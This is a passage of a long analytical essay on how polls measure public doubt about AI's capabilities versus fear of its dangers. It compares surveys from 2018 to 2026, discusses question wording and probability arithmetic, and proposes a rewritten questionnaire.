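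The labels also hide some doubters. Under the model's published probabilities, someone who expects AI to bring medical advances and nothing else on the list has a 79% chance of being an optimist and only a 16% chance of being a sceptic, though most people would call her unimpressed by AI. Someone who rejects all five outcomes has an 88% chance of being a sceptic. An assembly organiser who used a questionnaire like this to look for doubters would find the second person and miss the first.

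The superintelligence question combines capability and danger in one sentence, so the 66% who answered "will not" include both capability doubters and risk doubters, in unknown proportions. Together, the totals for this question and the jobs question imply that at least 5.5% of respondents doubted that machines would ever do all jobs as well as people but expected superintelligence to escape control. These views can be consistent, because "all types of jobs" includes plumbing and nursing, and a person might expect a machine to outwit a government before it can do a plumber's work.

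The level of capability doubt also depends on the date a survey asks about. About 13% of the Swedes expected machines to do every job within ten years, so 87% doubted it would happen by 2034, but only 72% doubted it would ever happen. In Britain, Public First (2024) found that 47% thought AI could reach a human level of intelligence by the end of the 2030s, slightly fewer than the year before. Britons may be readier than Swedes to expect advanced AI, but "could reach human-level intelligence" is also much easier to accept than "will do all types of jobs as well as humans". The Swedish study cites another survey in which even AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 when asked about tasks but 2116 when asked about occupations.

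Among Swedes who expected both machines that can do every job and uncontrollable superintelligence, those who expected the first sooner also tended to expect the second sooner. The correlation was 0.70, where 1 would be a perfect match. This is the study's most direct comparison of beliefs about capability and danger, but it leaves out people who doubted either one. Some people also seem to expect everything early, since the predicted dates for most pairs of outcomes were correlated, including medical advances and unemployment (0.37).

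People who rated their own knowledge of AI highly had 2.8 times the odds of being optimists rather than sceptics, but among those who expected uncontrollable superintelligence, self-declared experts tended to expect it slightly later. Doubt therefore does not seem to come simply from knowing little. Only a quarter of the people invited took part, and those bored by AI were presumably the most likely to ignore the letter, so the true share of sceptics may be higher.

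### The polls of autumn 2026

Many of the newest figures on worry come from a month when AI's dangers were constantly in the news. By mid-September 2026, current and former Anthropic employees had warned that AI could kill everyone, and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slower development. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) describes an online survey of 2,064 American adults that Public First conducted for Politico from 13 to 15 September. Of those surveyed, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk that it would, and 26% saw a moderate risk.

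News outlets mostly added these answers together. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* quotes Politico's summary that 63% think AI could destroy humanity one day. The Express Tribune's wire story, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), reports that about two-thirds warn of moderate risk, although more people chose one of the two higher answers (37%) than chose "moderate".

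Someone who doubts AI's capabilities could easily be among the 63%. Person A from the worked example put the total risk of catastrophe at 5.9%. Most people would call a 6% chance of a plane crash more than moderate, and A might reasonably say the same about a 6% chance of catastrophe for humanity. But A might also choose a lower answer because 6% is a small number, and so might B, whose total was the same.

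On 30 September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 38% of American adults were very concerned, and 35% somewhat concerned, that "future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival". Asked what worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents, while 2% volunteered that there would be no harm and 12% gave no opinion. These totals mean that at least a quarter of Americans were concerned about human survival but worried more about misuse than about loss of control. Someone who doubts AI's capabilities can easily hold this view, because a person misusing AI can supply the cunning it lacks.

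The minimum overlap between two groups can be calculated from their totals only when both totals describe the same population at the same time. Quinnipiac's 73% came a year after the 61% who doubted AI, so the two figures don't establish that at least 34% of Americans were both doubtful and concerned. If capability doubt had fallen below 27% by September 2026, the two groups need not have overlapped at all. Such a large fall seems unlikely, but Quinnipiac's figures don't rule it out.

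CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most of the 2,051 American adults in a YouGov poll, conducted from 16 to 18 September, worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. Only 33% chose this worry in Quinnipiac's poll, but that does not contradict the YouGov result, because Quinnipiac made people choose between it and misuse, and many who chose misuse may fear both. According to CBS's summary, Americans wanted to slow AI's development but not stop it. Quinnipiac similarly found that 47% favoured slowing down and 30% favoured stopping until someone can evaluate the safety of powerful systems. In Politico's poll, 48% supported a pause and 31% supported continued development.

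None of these policy answers shows whether a respondent believes in AI's capabilities or doubts them. The bookkeeper could support a pause because she regards AI as a shoddy product, or oppose one because she thinks AI is not capable enough to need it. Quinnipiac found that 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, so doubters who don't support the standards can make up at most 14% of the public. If capability doubt is anywhere near as common as it was in 2025, most doubters must support such standards.

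Polls from October found similar results but show more clearly what people fear. *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, from The Pulse of NH, describes an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos survey in which 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computers, 65% that it would eliminate many jobs, and 62% that people would lose the ability to make decisions without it. Human extinction came last, at 33%. So at least 40% of Americans see a high risk of hacking but not of extinction, and either kind of doubt could explain the difference.

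Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* reports on an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC. In the poll, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, and about eight in ten considered it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver interviewed for the article, worried most about losing his job to self-driving lorries. He also brought up *Terminator* and said he did not know where AI would end up. Losing his job would require only a machine that can drive, so he could worry about that and still doubt that advanced AI will ever exist.

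Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026) reports a Russian poll in which the firm Russian Field asked 1,800 adults online, between 3 and 6 November, whether fears of AI slipping out of human control were justified or exaggerated. The newspaper puts "justified" at over 60%, but "definitely" (18%) and "rather" (41%) add up to 59%. Another 31% thought the fears exaggerated, an answer that both kinds of doubter can give, and 10% found it hard to say. Older Russians were the most likely to find the fears justified (68% of those over 60, against 49% of those under 30), whereas in the ABC poll younger Americans were the most likely to consider AI bad for society. Age alone is evidently a poor guide to who worries, although the two polls asked different questions.

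Party politics may also be changing Americans' answers without changing their view of the technology. In October 2025, YouGov found that 64% of both Democrats and Republicans thought AI would never surpass human intelligence, and Republicans were slightly more likely to expect a mostly negative effect on humanity (51% against 45%). By late September 2026, 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows that the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives hardly changed (45% and 44%). President Trump had called the warnings a "hoax", according to The Pulse of NH.

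Conservatives may have become more doubtful about AI's capabilities than liberals since 2025, which would explain some of the gap. I would not assume so, since people can also follow politicians they trust when judging a public danger. Some people who answer "not serious" may therefore be expressing political loyalty rather than doubt about what AI can do.

### The missing table

Pollsters publish breakdowns by their standard categories, and none of those described here shows how concern about AI varies with belief about its capabilities. YouGov's October 2025 tables break answers down by demographic group and vote, and the split reported from Politico's poll is by vote in the 2024 election. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026), which covers two survey waves of about 1,300 Americans each, breaks answers down by party, age and how much people use AI.

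How often people use AI is a poor proxy for doubt about its capabilities, though it is the closest one, since heavy users think more highly of AI's abilities. If people who never use AI are more worried than daily users, doubt might be causing the worry, but they might equally avoid AI because they are worried.

*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken from 29 May to 3 June 2026. In the poll, 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, and 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. From those totals alone, the share who expected extinction without making AI a top issue could have been anything from 21% to 27%. The published figure is 25%, which leaves about 2% who did both. So roughly 7% of the voters who expected extinction ranked AI among their top issues, compared with 5% or 6% of everyone else. These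 numbers are approximate because of rounding, but expecting extinction seems to have made very little difference to voters' priorities.

Jain argues that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see AI's effects in their own lives. Some of the 27% may also have answered without holding a real opinion, or may expect extinction so far in the future that food prices matter more to them. The joint figure doesn't show which of these explanations is right, but it rules out the idea that most people who call extinction likely treat it as an emergency. A joint figure for doubt about AI's capabilities and fear of destruction would show which row of the overlap table describes America.

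YouGov could report how many doubters worry about extinction without new interviews, because the same 1,770 people answered both questions in October 2025. Until a pollster publishes that figure, the existing evidence only allows a guess. Doubters probably worry somewhat less about extinction, as the experts in O'Donovan's survey did, but many still worry about it, and more worry about misuse, jobs or democracy.

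Even a complete table would describe opinion at only one moment. If next year's table showed less doubt about AI's capabilities and more fear, former doubters might have become frightened once they took AI seriously. Or they might have stopped doubting without becoming afraid, while people who had always expected advanced AI grew more afraid. To find out, a pollster would have to ask the same people both questions again.

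## How wording and answer scales affect the result

Putting both questions to the same people only helps if each question measures what it is meant to measure. In spring 2023, YouGov asked Americans how concerned they were about the possibility of AI ending the human race, and 18% were very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned. That April, Rethink Priorities repeated much of the poll with different wording and a sample of 2,444 American adults, and estimated that 72% worried little or not at all about AI in their daily lives.

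AI has changed too much since then for either figure to be a guide to current opinion, but the gaps between the results for different wordings are still instructive. Wording may explain only part of a gap, because the pollsters surveyed different people on different dates rather than comparing the wordings in a survey experiment.

### The definition of AI

Rethink Priorities also adapted a question from a January 2023 Monmouth University poll, but left out Monmouth's description of AI as "computers that can think for themselves". In Monmouth's poll, 9% of respondents expected AI to do more good than harm, 41% expected more harm and 46% expected equal amounts. Rethink Priorities found that 48% expected more good, 31% more harm and 19% equal amounts.

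Rethink Priorities offered finer gradations of good and harm than Monmouth, which would have drawn people who leaned slightly either way out of the middle. But the middle share was 27 points lower and the "more good" share was 39 points higher, so this can't explain at least 12 points of the increase. The definition could plausibly explain them, though Monmouth's sample was also smaller (805 people) and a few months older.

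Someone who doubts AI's capabilities may respond to a question about "computers that can think for themselves" in two ways. She may decide that no such computer exists, answer about the chatbot at work, and say that it will do little harm. Or she may accept the description, picture a machine from a film, and say that it would do great harm. A pollster would read the first answer as confidence in advanced AI and the second as fear of it, although her only belief is that nobody will ever build it. Asking about AI that can do a specific task, such as a bookkeeper's work without anyone checking it, makes this confusion less likely.

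### What the question takes for granted

A definition can also include the danger that the question is supposed to measure. *Study Report*, by Travis M., describes a survey of 403 Americans run in October 2025 by Clearer Thinking, a group that publishes research and tools on reasoning. Participants rated 16 possible concerns about AI, one at a time and in random order, from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"). Clearer Thinking randomly assigned 200 of them to see a one-sentence definition of each concern, and the other 203 to see the same sentence followed by a longer description with examples.

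Superintelligence ranked 13th of 16 concerns when Clearer Thinking pooled the two groups. Misinformation ranked first and the suffering of AI systems last. The exact rank means little because the margins of error of many neighbouring concerns overlap. Superintelligence still scored above 2, or "somewhat concerned".

The one-sentence definition of superintelligence combined three claims: that it drastically surpasses people in every domain, gains the power to shape civilisation, and might use this power harmfully. People who doubt that AI could become this capable and people who doubt that it would do harm could both answer "not at all concerned", so the ranking doesn't distinguish between Americans who find superintelligence far-fetched and those who find it harmless. Travis M. has the same difficulty interpreting the answers about AI suffering, and suggests that participants either thought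 it improbable or did not think it would matter morally.

The group that read the longer descriptions was only 0.14 points more concerned, a difference that could easily be due to chance, even though the description of superintelligence went from a billion coordinated AIs to the end of all life on Earth. The figure seems to be an average over all 16 concerns, so concern about superintelligence may have changed by more or less than that. Travis M. suggests that people already had stable views, or were already so worried that there was little room for more. Doubt about AI's capabilities is another possible reason. The description argued at length that people might be unable to control a superintelligence, but it offered little support for the idea that one will ever exist beyond the remark that AI gets smarter every year.

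Other questions assume that AI works. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) criticize much of the research on how the public sees AI's dangers for this. They instead gave 960 Americans scenarios in which a fictional chatbot fails, based on publicly reported incidents. In one, a user is cooking for a friend with a nut allergy, and the chatbot suggests a recipe that includes a cereal with nuts in it. The bookkeeper could answer a question like that from experience. If a pollster asked her only whether AI might become too powerful, she would say no, and the pollster would count her as having no worries about AI.

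### The time frame

YouGov also asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction, without giving a date, and 44% answered "very likely" or "somewhat likely". Rethink Priorities asked about two periods, and estimated that 9% of Americans considered extinction at least moderately likely within ten years and 22% within 50. The two pollsters also used different answer scales, so the date may not explain the whole gap between 44% and 22%. The rise from 9% to 22% is better evidence that the time period affects answers, because the same people used the same scale both times.

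Someone who expects AI to stay weak for another century could honestly answer "somewhat likely" to the undated question and "not at all likely" to the ten-year one. A journalist would take her for an alarmist based on the first answer, but might conclude from the second that she trusts AI companies to keep their products safe.

Questions about AI's capability and its harm also need the same date if an analyst is to compare them. Rethink Priorities asked whether AI would "ultimately" become more intelligent than people, and 67% thought this at least moderately likely. Subtracting the 22% who feared extinction within 50 years doesn't show that at least 45% expect superhuman AI but doubt the risk, because some of that 45% may expect superhuman AI in 2100 and disaster soon afterwards.

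### Likelihood, severity, worry and priority

The answer scale in YouGov's question used the word "concerned". Rethink Priorities pointed out that respondents might use it to report how likely they think extinction is, how bad it would be, or how anxious they feel. Respondents might also mean how much they want the government to do about the risk.

Someone who doubts AI's capabilities may give very different answers about likelihood, severity, worry and priority. She might rate extinction by AI as very unlikely but as severe as anyone else would, not worry about it, and prefer that the government spend its time on hospitals. If she answers "very concerned" because extinction would be terrible, the pollster will think that she expects it. The pollster may also take "not at all concerned" to mean that she considers advanced AI safe, when her reason is that she doesn't think it could cause extinction.

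Polls from 2023 show how large the difference can be. In a YouGov poll, 46% of respondents said they were concerned about AI ending the human race, but only 28% told Rethink Priorities that they worried a fair amount or more about negative effects of any kind from AI. When Rethink Priorities asked for the single most likely cause of human extinction, 4% chose AI and 42% chose nuclear war. Campaigners and sceptics could therefore both quote these polls accurately while giving very different impressions of public concern.

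The word "risk" is no clearer than "concerned". Li and colleagues adapt a definition from the American standards body NIST and define risk as a combination of an event's probability and the size of its consequences. A respondent who rates a risk as low may therefore mean that the event is unlikely, that its consequences would be mild, or both.

One study did separate some of these judgements. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts. A panel company recruited the public sample to resemble the population in age, sex, social status and region. The researchers found the experts, most of whom were German, through their own contacts and recent publications.

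Each participant rated 15 scenarios chosen at random from a list of 71, which ranged from AI improving our health to AI destroying humanity. For each scenario, they judged:

- expectation: whether it would happen within ten years
- risk: how risky it was for them personally
- benefit: how useful it was
- value: whether it would be positive or negative, assuming it came true

They answered on six-point scales, which the researchers converted to run from −100 to +100.

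On average, the experts rated the developments as more likely than the public did (+25 against +13) and less risky (+19 against +35). But the experts were more doubtful about some of the most dramatic scenarios. For example, the public leaned towards expecting AI to be more intelligent than humans within ten years (+18), while the experts leaned slightly against it (−6).

Members of the public who expected more from AI also tended to see more risk in it, but only slightly. The correlation was 0.21, so differences in expectation account for less than 5% of the differences in perceived risk. Among the experts it was 0.14, too weak to distinguish from zero in such a small sample. The researchers also compared the scenarios with one another and found no statistically significant relation, in either group, between how likely people thought a development was and how risky they thought it was.

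If people's doubt about AI's capabilities largely determined how much danger they saw, these correlations should be much stronger. The study still does not provide the missing table comparing doubt with fear, because its measure of expectation covers far more than capability. It averages each person's answers across 15 scenarios, some about what AI can do (drive cars) and others about what it might cause (divide society).

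Ratings of individual scenarios suggest that people may consider likelihood as well as severity when asked about "risk". Experts rated the personal risk of AI destroying humanity at +31, less than half their rating for AI knowing everything about them (+74). This makes no sense as a judgement of severity alone, since the experts would be among those destroyed. They probably also considered the likelihood of AI destroying humanity, which they rated at −76. Only about 25 experts rated each scenario, so these figures are rough, but people who doubt AI's capabilities may well be doing the same thing when they rate a catastrophe as "low risk".

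The public's ratings, from about 230 people per scenario, are stranger. On average, they judged it worse for criminals to misuse AI (−66) than for AI to destroy humanity (−43). They also considered AI that destroys humanity less useless (−29) than AI that creates valuable works of art (−38). Presumably few people would defend either view. The typical participant finished in under ten minutes, which leaves less than eight seconds for each rating, so some people may have ticked boxes without picturing the scenario. Brauner and colleagues also left out a midpoint on the scales to encourage decisive answers, so people with no opinion had to lean one way or the other.

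### "Never" and "don't know"

A poll question about when AI will reach some level needs to include "never" as an answer. Suppose 60 people out of 100 would name a year and 40 think it will never happen. The median forecast for the whole group is roughly the 50th-earliest year, which is later than most of the 60 expect. If the pollster offers only years and all 40 doubters leave the question blank, the median becomes roughly the 30th-earliest year, and the public seems to expect advanced AI sooner than it does. If doubters instead pick the last year on the list, they will look like people who expect slow progress.

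A likelihood scale can also group people who think something is impossible with people who think it is very unlikely. In Rethink Priorities' poll, 15% called it "not at all likely" that AI would become more intelligent than people. Some of them may have been certain that no machine can think, and others may have put the chance at 1%. An impressive new system might change the minds of the second group, but probably not the first.

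Leaving out "don't know" causes a different problem, because people then give opinions they did not have before. *The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (Converse, 1964) provides the classic evidence, from interviews with the same Americans about policy in 1956, 1958 and 1960. People's answers in one interview only weakly predicted their answers two years later (the correlations were between 0.3 and 0.5), although the national totals hardly changed. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the correlations should have been weaker over four years than over two, but they were about the same. Converse concluded that many respondents had no real opinion and were choosing more or less at random. Smith (1981) reviews this argument in *Nonattitudes*.

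In his simplest model, everyone either has a fixed opinion or guesses. Guessers choose between two answers as if tossing a coin, so half of them repeat their earlier answer. This means there are twice as many guessers as people who switch sides, so if 15% switch, 30% are guessing. The model predicted the later answers almost perfectly for a question about leaving electric power and housing to private business.

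Critics such as the political scientist Christopher Achen blamed vague questions rather than respondents. Smith thinks both sides drew the line too sharply, and that opinions range from settled, through weak and confused, to none at all. The dispute may not matter much for pollsters who ask about AI, since plain, concrete questions make sense whichever side is right. But they could not safely use Converse's calculation to count guessers, because AI changes so much in two years that many people who switched answers would have had good reason to.

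George Bishop and his colleagues at the University of Cincinnati asked people whether the government should repeal the Public Affairs Act of 1975, a law the researchers had invented. According to Smith, 33% of a sample from the Cincinnati area took a side. In later experiments, Bishop, Tuchfarber and Oldendick (1986), in *Opinions on Fictitious Issues*, traced such answers largely to the pressure people feel when an interviewer expects a reply. Sturgis and Smith (2010), in *Fictitious issues revisited*, found that a significant minority of Britons also gave opinions on policies that did not exist.

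It helps to let people say they have no opinion. HuffPost reports that in one of Bishop's experiments, the share giving an opinion fell from 24% to 4% when people could answer that they hadn't thought much about the issue. When HuffPost and YouGov repeated the question online during Barack Obama's presidency and offered "unsure" as an option, 15% took a side.

Many people who are asked about something unfamiliar guess its meaning from the words rather than answer at random. Smith describes a question about the Monetary Control Act, a real but obscure law on bank regulation. Respondents took the name to mean a measure against inflation, and supported it because they opposed inflation. People can guess at "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" in the same way. Someone who has never seen the word "superintelligence" can tell that it means something very clever and, if the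 question also mentions risk, can guess that it is dangerous. They may then answer "likely" or "unlikely" according to how they feel about technology in general.

Feelings of that kind seem to strongly influence answers about AI. In the Clearer Thinking survey, people who were more concerned than others about one thing were usually more concerned about the rest, and a single factor accounted for about half the variation across all 16 concerns.

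Respondents also take cues from names. When HuffPost told people that President Obama wanted to repeal the invented law, 39% of Republicans but only 3% of Democrats disagreed. A pollster who mentions "leading scientists" or the president in a question about AI may learn mainly whom respondents trust. The effect is not always large. YouGov found between 58% and 61% support for a pause in some AI research across versions of its question, one of which mentioned that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed a letter calling for a pause. Rethink Priorities told respondents that "some" leaders had signed and that others disagreed, and still found 51% in favour.

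Without a "don't know" option, an analyst will count some people as capability doubters when they only wanted to get past an unfamiliar word. But a "don't know" option can also hide real doubters. A doubter might choose it because she finds the question silly, and the analyst would record that she has no opinion. Smith's review suggests that this kind of loss is common. In a 1956 American survey, about a third of the people who did not take a side were torn between the answers or thought it depended, rather than lacking an opinion. A pollster can separate people who have no opinion from those who are undecided by offering both "I haven't thought about this" and "I've thought about it but can't decide".

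### One question rewritten

YouGov's question about the end of the human race leaves respondents to decide what AI is, when the disaster might happen and what "concerned" means. The six items below specify all three, using the capability and the catastrophe from the earlier formula.

| | Question | Answers | What it records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | In the past month, how often have you worried about harm from AI? | Never; once or twice; most weeks; most days | Worry |
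| 2 | As far as you know, can the best AI available today do a full day of office work without anyone checking it? | Yes; no | Capability doubt about the present |
| 3 | When, if ever, will AI be able to do most office work as well as experienced staff, without anyone checking it? | It already can; by 2030; 2031 to 2040; after 2040; never | Capability doubt about the future |
| 4 | Suppose AI became able to do this in 2030. What is the chance that AI would cause a disaster that killed at least a tenth of humanity by 2040? | None; less than 1 in 100; 1 to 10 in 100; 11 to 50 in 100; more than 50 in 100 | Risk doubt |
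| 5 | Suppose instead that AI still could not do this in 2040. What is the chance that AI would have caused such a disaster by then? | As for item 4 | Fear of weaker AI |
| 6 | Should the government do more to prevent such a disaster than it does to prevent pandemics, less, or about the same? | More; less; about the same | Priority |

Items 2 to 6 should also include the two options for people who have no answer. The item on worry comes first because the later items describe a catastrophe, which might make people report more worry than they had felt before reading them. There is no separate item on severity because the death toll is the same for everyone.

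The bookkeeper and the nurse both answered "unlikely" to the single question about catastrophe, but their answers now differ. She says "no" to item 2 and "never" to item 3. He says "2031 to 2040" to item 3 and "less than 1 in 100" to item 4. Someone who fears software that makes mistakes more than software that is clever will give a higher number for item 5 than for item 4. A pollster who asked only about superintelligence would not have learned of that fear.

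Item 3 records a best guess but not the person's confidence in it, so an analyst cannot use the answers directly in the formula. "Office work" will mean different things to a lawyer and a receptionist. Items 4 and 5 don't separate misuse from loss of control, which would take another question. Pollsters would also need to test the wording on a few dozen people first, asking them to think aloud as they answer.

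If respondents who answer "never" to item 3 skip item 4, only people who expect advanced AI will say how dangerous it would be, and the pollster will not learn which of the people who doubt AI's capabilities also doubt the risk. Pollsters may be tempted to allow the skip because item 4 asks these respondents to suppose something they have just ruled out.

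## Asking people to suppose a capability they doubt

People can say what would follow from something they don't expect to happen. A man who is sure the river will never reach his street can still say that a flood would ruin his carpets, and nobody would conclude that he now fears one. A conditional question relies on the same ability. A bookkeeper can say that AI will never do most office work without someone checking it, then add that if it did, she would put the chance of a catastrophe at one in two.

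She can call advanced AI as dangerous as she likes without raising her estimate of the actual risk. In the earlier formula, if her P(C) is zero, then P(C) · P(H|C) is zero whatever value she gives P(H|C), so her total is P(H|not C).

The usual definition of P(H|C) divides by P(C), so P(H|C) is undefined when P(C) is zero. This affects how an interviewer should phrase the question. If asked "If it turns out in 2030 that AI can do this", the bookkeeper may imagine finding out that she was wrong and reason that progress must have been too fast for anyone to control. If asked "If AI were able to do this", she can picture a different world without explaining how it came about. The first wording is closer to P(H|C), but someone who has ruled the capability out completely may only be able to answer the second. An interviewer who switches between them will get answers to two different questions.

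### The questions in order

The interviewer first describes the capability by the work it does, because people disagree about what counts as AI. Ipsos, a polling company, ran a 13.5-hour public dialogue on AI with 45 people for the British government. *AI Skills for Life and Work* (Seaman, Bellamy and Radukic, 2026) reports that some of them disputed whether the predictive text on their phones was AI.

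The description should also separate what AI can do from what organisations use it for. In a companion report to *AI Skills for Life and Work*, Seaman, Douglas and Radukic (2026) describe workshops where 105 employers, employees and AI specialists considered the public's expectations. One transport employer thought that much of what the group had discussed would need huge investment that was not going to come. Someone can doubt that the money will come and still believe that the technology would work.

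Next, the interviewer asks for the chance, out of 100, that AI will have the capability by a stated date. This question should come before any mention of disaster, which might affect the answer.

An interviewer might then introduce the supposition by saying, "You think this is very unlikely. But suppose AI could do it in 2030. What is the chance that it would cause a disaster by 2040?" Repeating the respondent's doubt shows her that she can answer without giving up that doubt.

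The interviewer then asks how likely the same disaster is if AI does not gain the capability. Without this question, someone who fears weak but badly supervised AI may include that risk in her previous answer.

Finally, the interviewer asks what the government should do in each case, and what it should do now, while nobody knows which case will arise. If AI could run an office, the bookkeeper might want companies to prove that it is safe before they sell it. If it could not, she might want them to pay for its mistakes. For now, she might accept a law on safety tests that takes effect only when AI reaches an agreed level. The nurse might want the same law because he expects AI to reach that level soon. They would then agree on a policy despite disagreeing about the technology. Somebody would still have to decide when AI had reached the level, and METR's measurements and Naam's calculations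 suggest that people could argue about that for a long time.

### When the answers do not add up

Suppose a respondent puts P(C) at 20%, P(H|C) at 40% and P(H|not C) at 5%. Her answers imply a total risk of:

0.20 × 0.40 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.08 + 0.04 = 0.12

But when the interviewer asks her directly for the chance of the disaster, she says 30%.

The interviewer can work out which of the respondent's answers could account for the gap of 18 percentage points. Raising P(H|C) alone cannot close it, because even if she were certain that the capability would lead to disaster, her total would be only 24%. With her other answers unchanged, she would have to raise P(C) to about 71% or P(H|not C) to 27.5%. She may therefore think advanced AI is more likely than she said, or be much more afraid of ordinary AI than her 5% suggests. The interviewer would not have known to ask about either possibility from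 the 30% alone.

There are other explanations. She may have had a smaller disaster or a later date in mind when she gave the direct estimate. She may have used 30% to express how worried she is. And 30% is halfway between 20% and 40%, so she may have averaged two numbers she should have multiplied.

An interviewer who tells a respondent that her answer "should be" 12% assumes that her estimates of the parts are right and her estimate of the total is wrong. She may have thought about the total for years and about the parts for ten seconds. If she accepts 12% out of politeness, her answers will be consistent, but the opinion recorded will be the interviewer's. It would be better to show her both figures, ask what she was thinking of each time, and let her change any of her answers or none. The researcher should keep both the original and the revised answers. Consistency also doesn't make an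 opinion correct, since a person who answers zero to every question is consistent too.

Researchers also need to multiply the two probabilities separately for each person. Suppose half of a sample puts P(C) at 90% and P(H|C) at 10%, and the other half puts P(C) at 10% and P(H|C) at 90%. Leaving aside the risk from weaker AI, everyone's answers imply a risk of 9%. But both averages are 50%, and multiplying them gives 25%.

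### An American survey from 2018

The Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of the University of Oxford, used part of this method early, in Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe's report *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019). YouGov interviewed 2,387 people and matched them down to a final sample of 2,000 (*Appendix A*). The chapter *High-level machine intelligence* covers three questions that the whole sample answered about that technology: when it would arrive, what it would do to humanity, and whether they supported building it.

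Zhang and Dafoe defined high-level machine intelligence as machines that can do nearly every task that matters to today's economy, and do each one better than a typical person. They told respondents to ignore tasks that law or culture restricts to humans, such as jury service. Describing the technology by the work it can do was sensible, but their one example, asking the subtle common-sense questions that a travel agent would ask, is now out of date. A chatbot can ask those questions, so a respondent in 2026 might think the technology already exists, although no AI can do nearly all of the work in the economy.

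The median respondent put the chance of high-level machine intelligence at 54% by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 88% by 2068. AI researchers surveyed in 2016, who saw a stricter definition, had given a 50% chance by 2061. Zhang and Dafoe thought the gap was too large for the difference in definitions to explain, partly because Americans in a 2017 pilot had also given early dates for "human-level AI".

In calculating the 54% median, Zhang and Dafoe replaced "I don't know" answers, given by 13% of respondents, with the average forecast, which was also 54%. The figures in *Appendix B*, which reprints the questionnaire, imply that the median falls among these replaced answers, so the "median respondent" gave no forecast. Among people who did give one, the median was between 40% and 60%, so the result is roughly right.

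The question about consequences began, "Suppose that high-level machine intelligence could be developed one day." Its overall impact on humanity would be good according to 27% of respondents, more or less neutral according to 21%, and bad according to 34%, including 12% who chose "extremely bad, possibly human extinction". Another 18% did not know. Of the respondents, 31% supported building it, 27% opposed it, 29% did neither, and 12% did not know. So at least 6% gave a position on building the technology, even if a neutral one, although they did not know what its impact would be.

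People who expected a better outcome were much more likely to support development (a correlation of 0.69). Doubt that the technology would arrive seems to have been separate from support for developing it. Respondents with computing or engineering degrees gave it a lower average chance of arriving by 2068 than other people did (69% against 81%), while those with programming or computer science experience, a larger group, were more supportive of building it.

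"Could be developed one day" is a weak supposition, because respondents need only grant that the technology is possible. Someone who thought it possible but very unlikely could have answered "more or less neutral" because she expected it to have no impact. Zhang and Dafoe did not ask what would happen without high-level machine intelligence, so nobody can use their results to calculate a total risk.

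A few of the forecasts fail a simple consistency check. For the 50-year period, 46 people put the chance that the technology would exist below 5%, but only 29 did so for the 20-year period. At least 17 people therefore gave either a higher chance for the earlier date or no usable answer for it. Giving a higher chance for the earlier date could be careless, since more time should give inventors more chances, or it could be deliberate. The question asked whether the technology would *exist* in 50 years, and some people may have expected a ban or a collapse of civilisation before then. If an interviewer had "corrected" their answers, the survey would have lost that view.

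The chapter does not compare people's forecasts with the consequences they expected. However, Zhang and Dafoe put their data in a public archive, so anyone could check whether Americans who doubted the technology in 2018 were more or less afraid of it than those who expected it. The answer would be out of date, but the pollsters of 2025 and 2026 have not published their own version of this table.

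### People who will not suppose it

Some people refuse the premise. They may keep saying "but it can't" when the interviewer asks them to suppose that it can, or give a low risk estimate to show that they reject the question. The analyst will then record that they doubt the risk, when they have only repeated that they doubt the capability.

Zhang and Dafoe's survey doesn't establish whether people will suppose a capability they doubt. About 82% of respondents answered the question about the consequences of high-level machine intelligence, but only 7% of the sample put the chance of its being developed by 2068 below 40%. Since 18% answered "don't know" about the consequences, all of these doubters could have been among them. The survey does show that people will think about a capability they half expect, which is much easier.

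Refusing to suppose the capability can also be reasonable. Someone may believe that running an office takes a kind of judgement that only living people have. To suppose that AI could run one, she must suppose that she is wrong about minds, and she may have no idea what else would then be true. The questionnaire should let her say "I can't answer that", because it accurately reports her opinion.

With less determined doubters, an interviewer can start from a smaller capability. A bookkeeper might refuse to imagine AI running the whole office but easily imagine it processing every invoice for a year without supervision. She might then point out that a fraudster who learned to fool it could rob the firm for months. The interviewer can raise the capability one step at a time and note where she stops. Her answers show how she judges risk up to that point, and the analyst should not guess how she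 would judge it beyond that.

### Scenarios and vignettes

Researchers can replace a one-sentence supposition with a written scenario that describes a whole future. A vignette is shorter and describes a single situation, and researchers often vary its details at random, as in a survey experiment.

The UK's Government Office for Science (GO-Science) wrote five scenarios for AI in 2030 and rated each from 1 to 5 on several factors, including AI's capability and safety. Thinks, a research company, discussed the scenarios and their plausibility with 32 members of the public in three places. Each person attended two workshops. GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* (2025), which dates from January 2024, gives the results.

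| Scenario | Capability | Safety | Participants' view of its plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5 | 1 | Largely plausible |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 4 | 5 | Inevitable |
| AI "Wild West" | 3 | 2 | Somewhat plausible if government does not regulate well |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 5 | 4 | Mixed, though some found it quite plausible |
| AI Disappoints | 1 | 4 | Divided |

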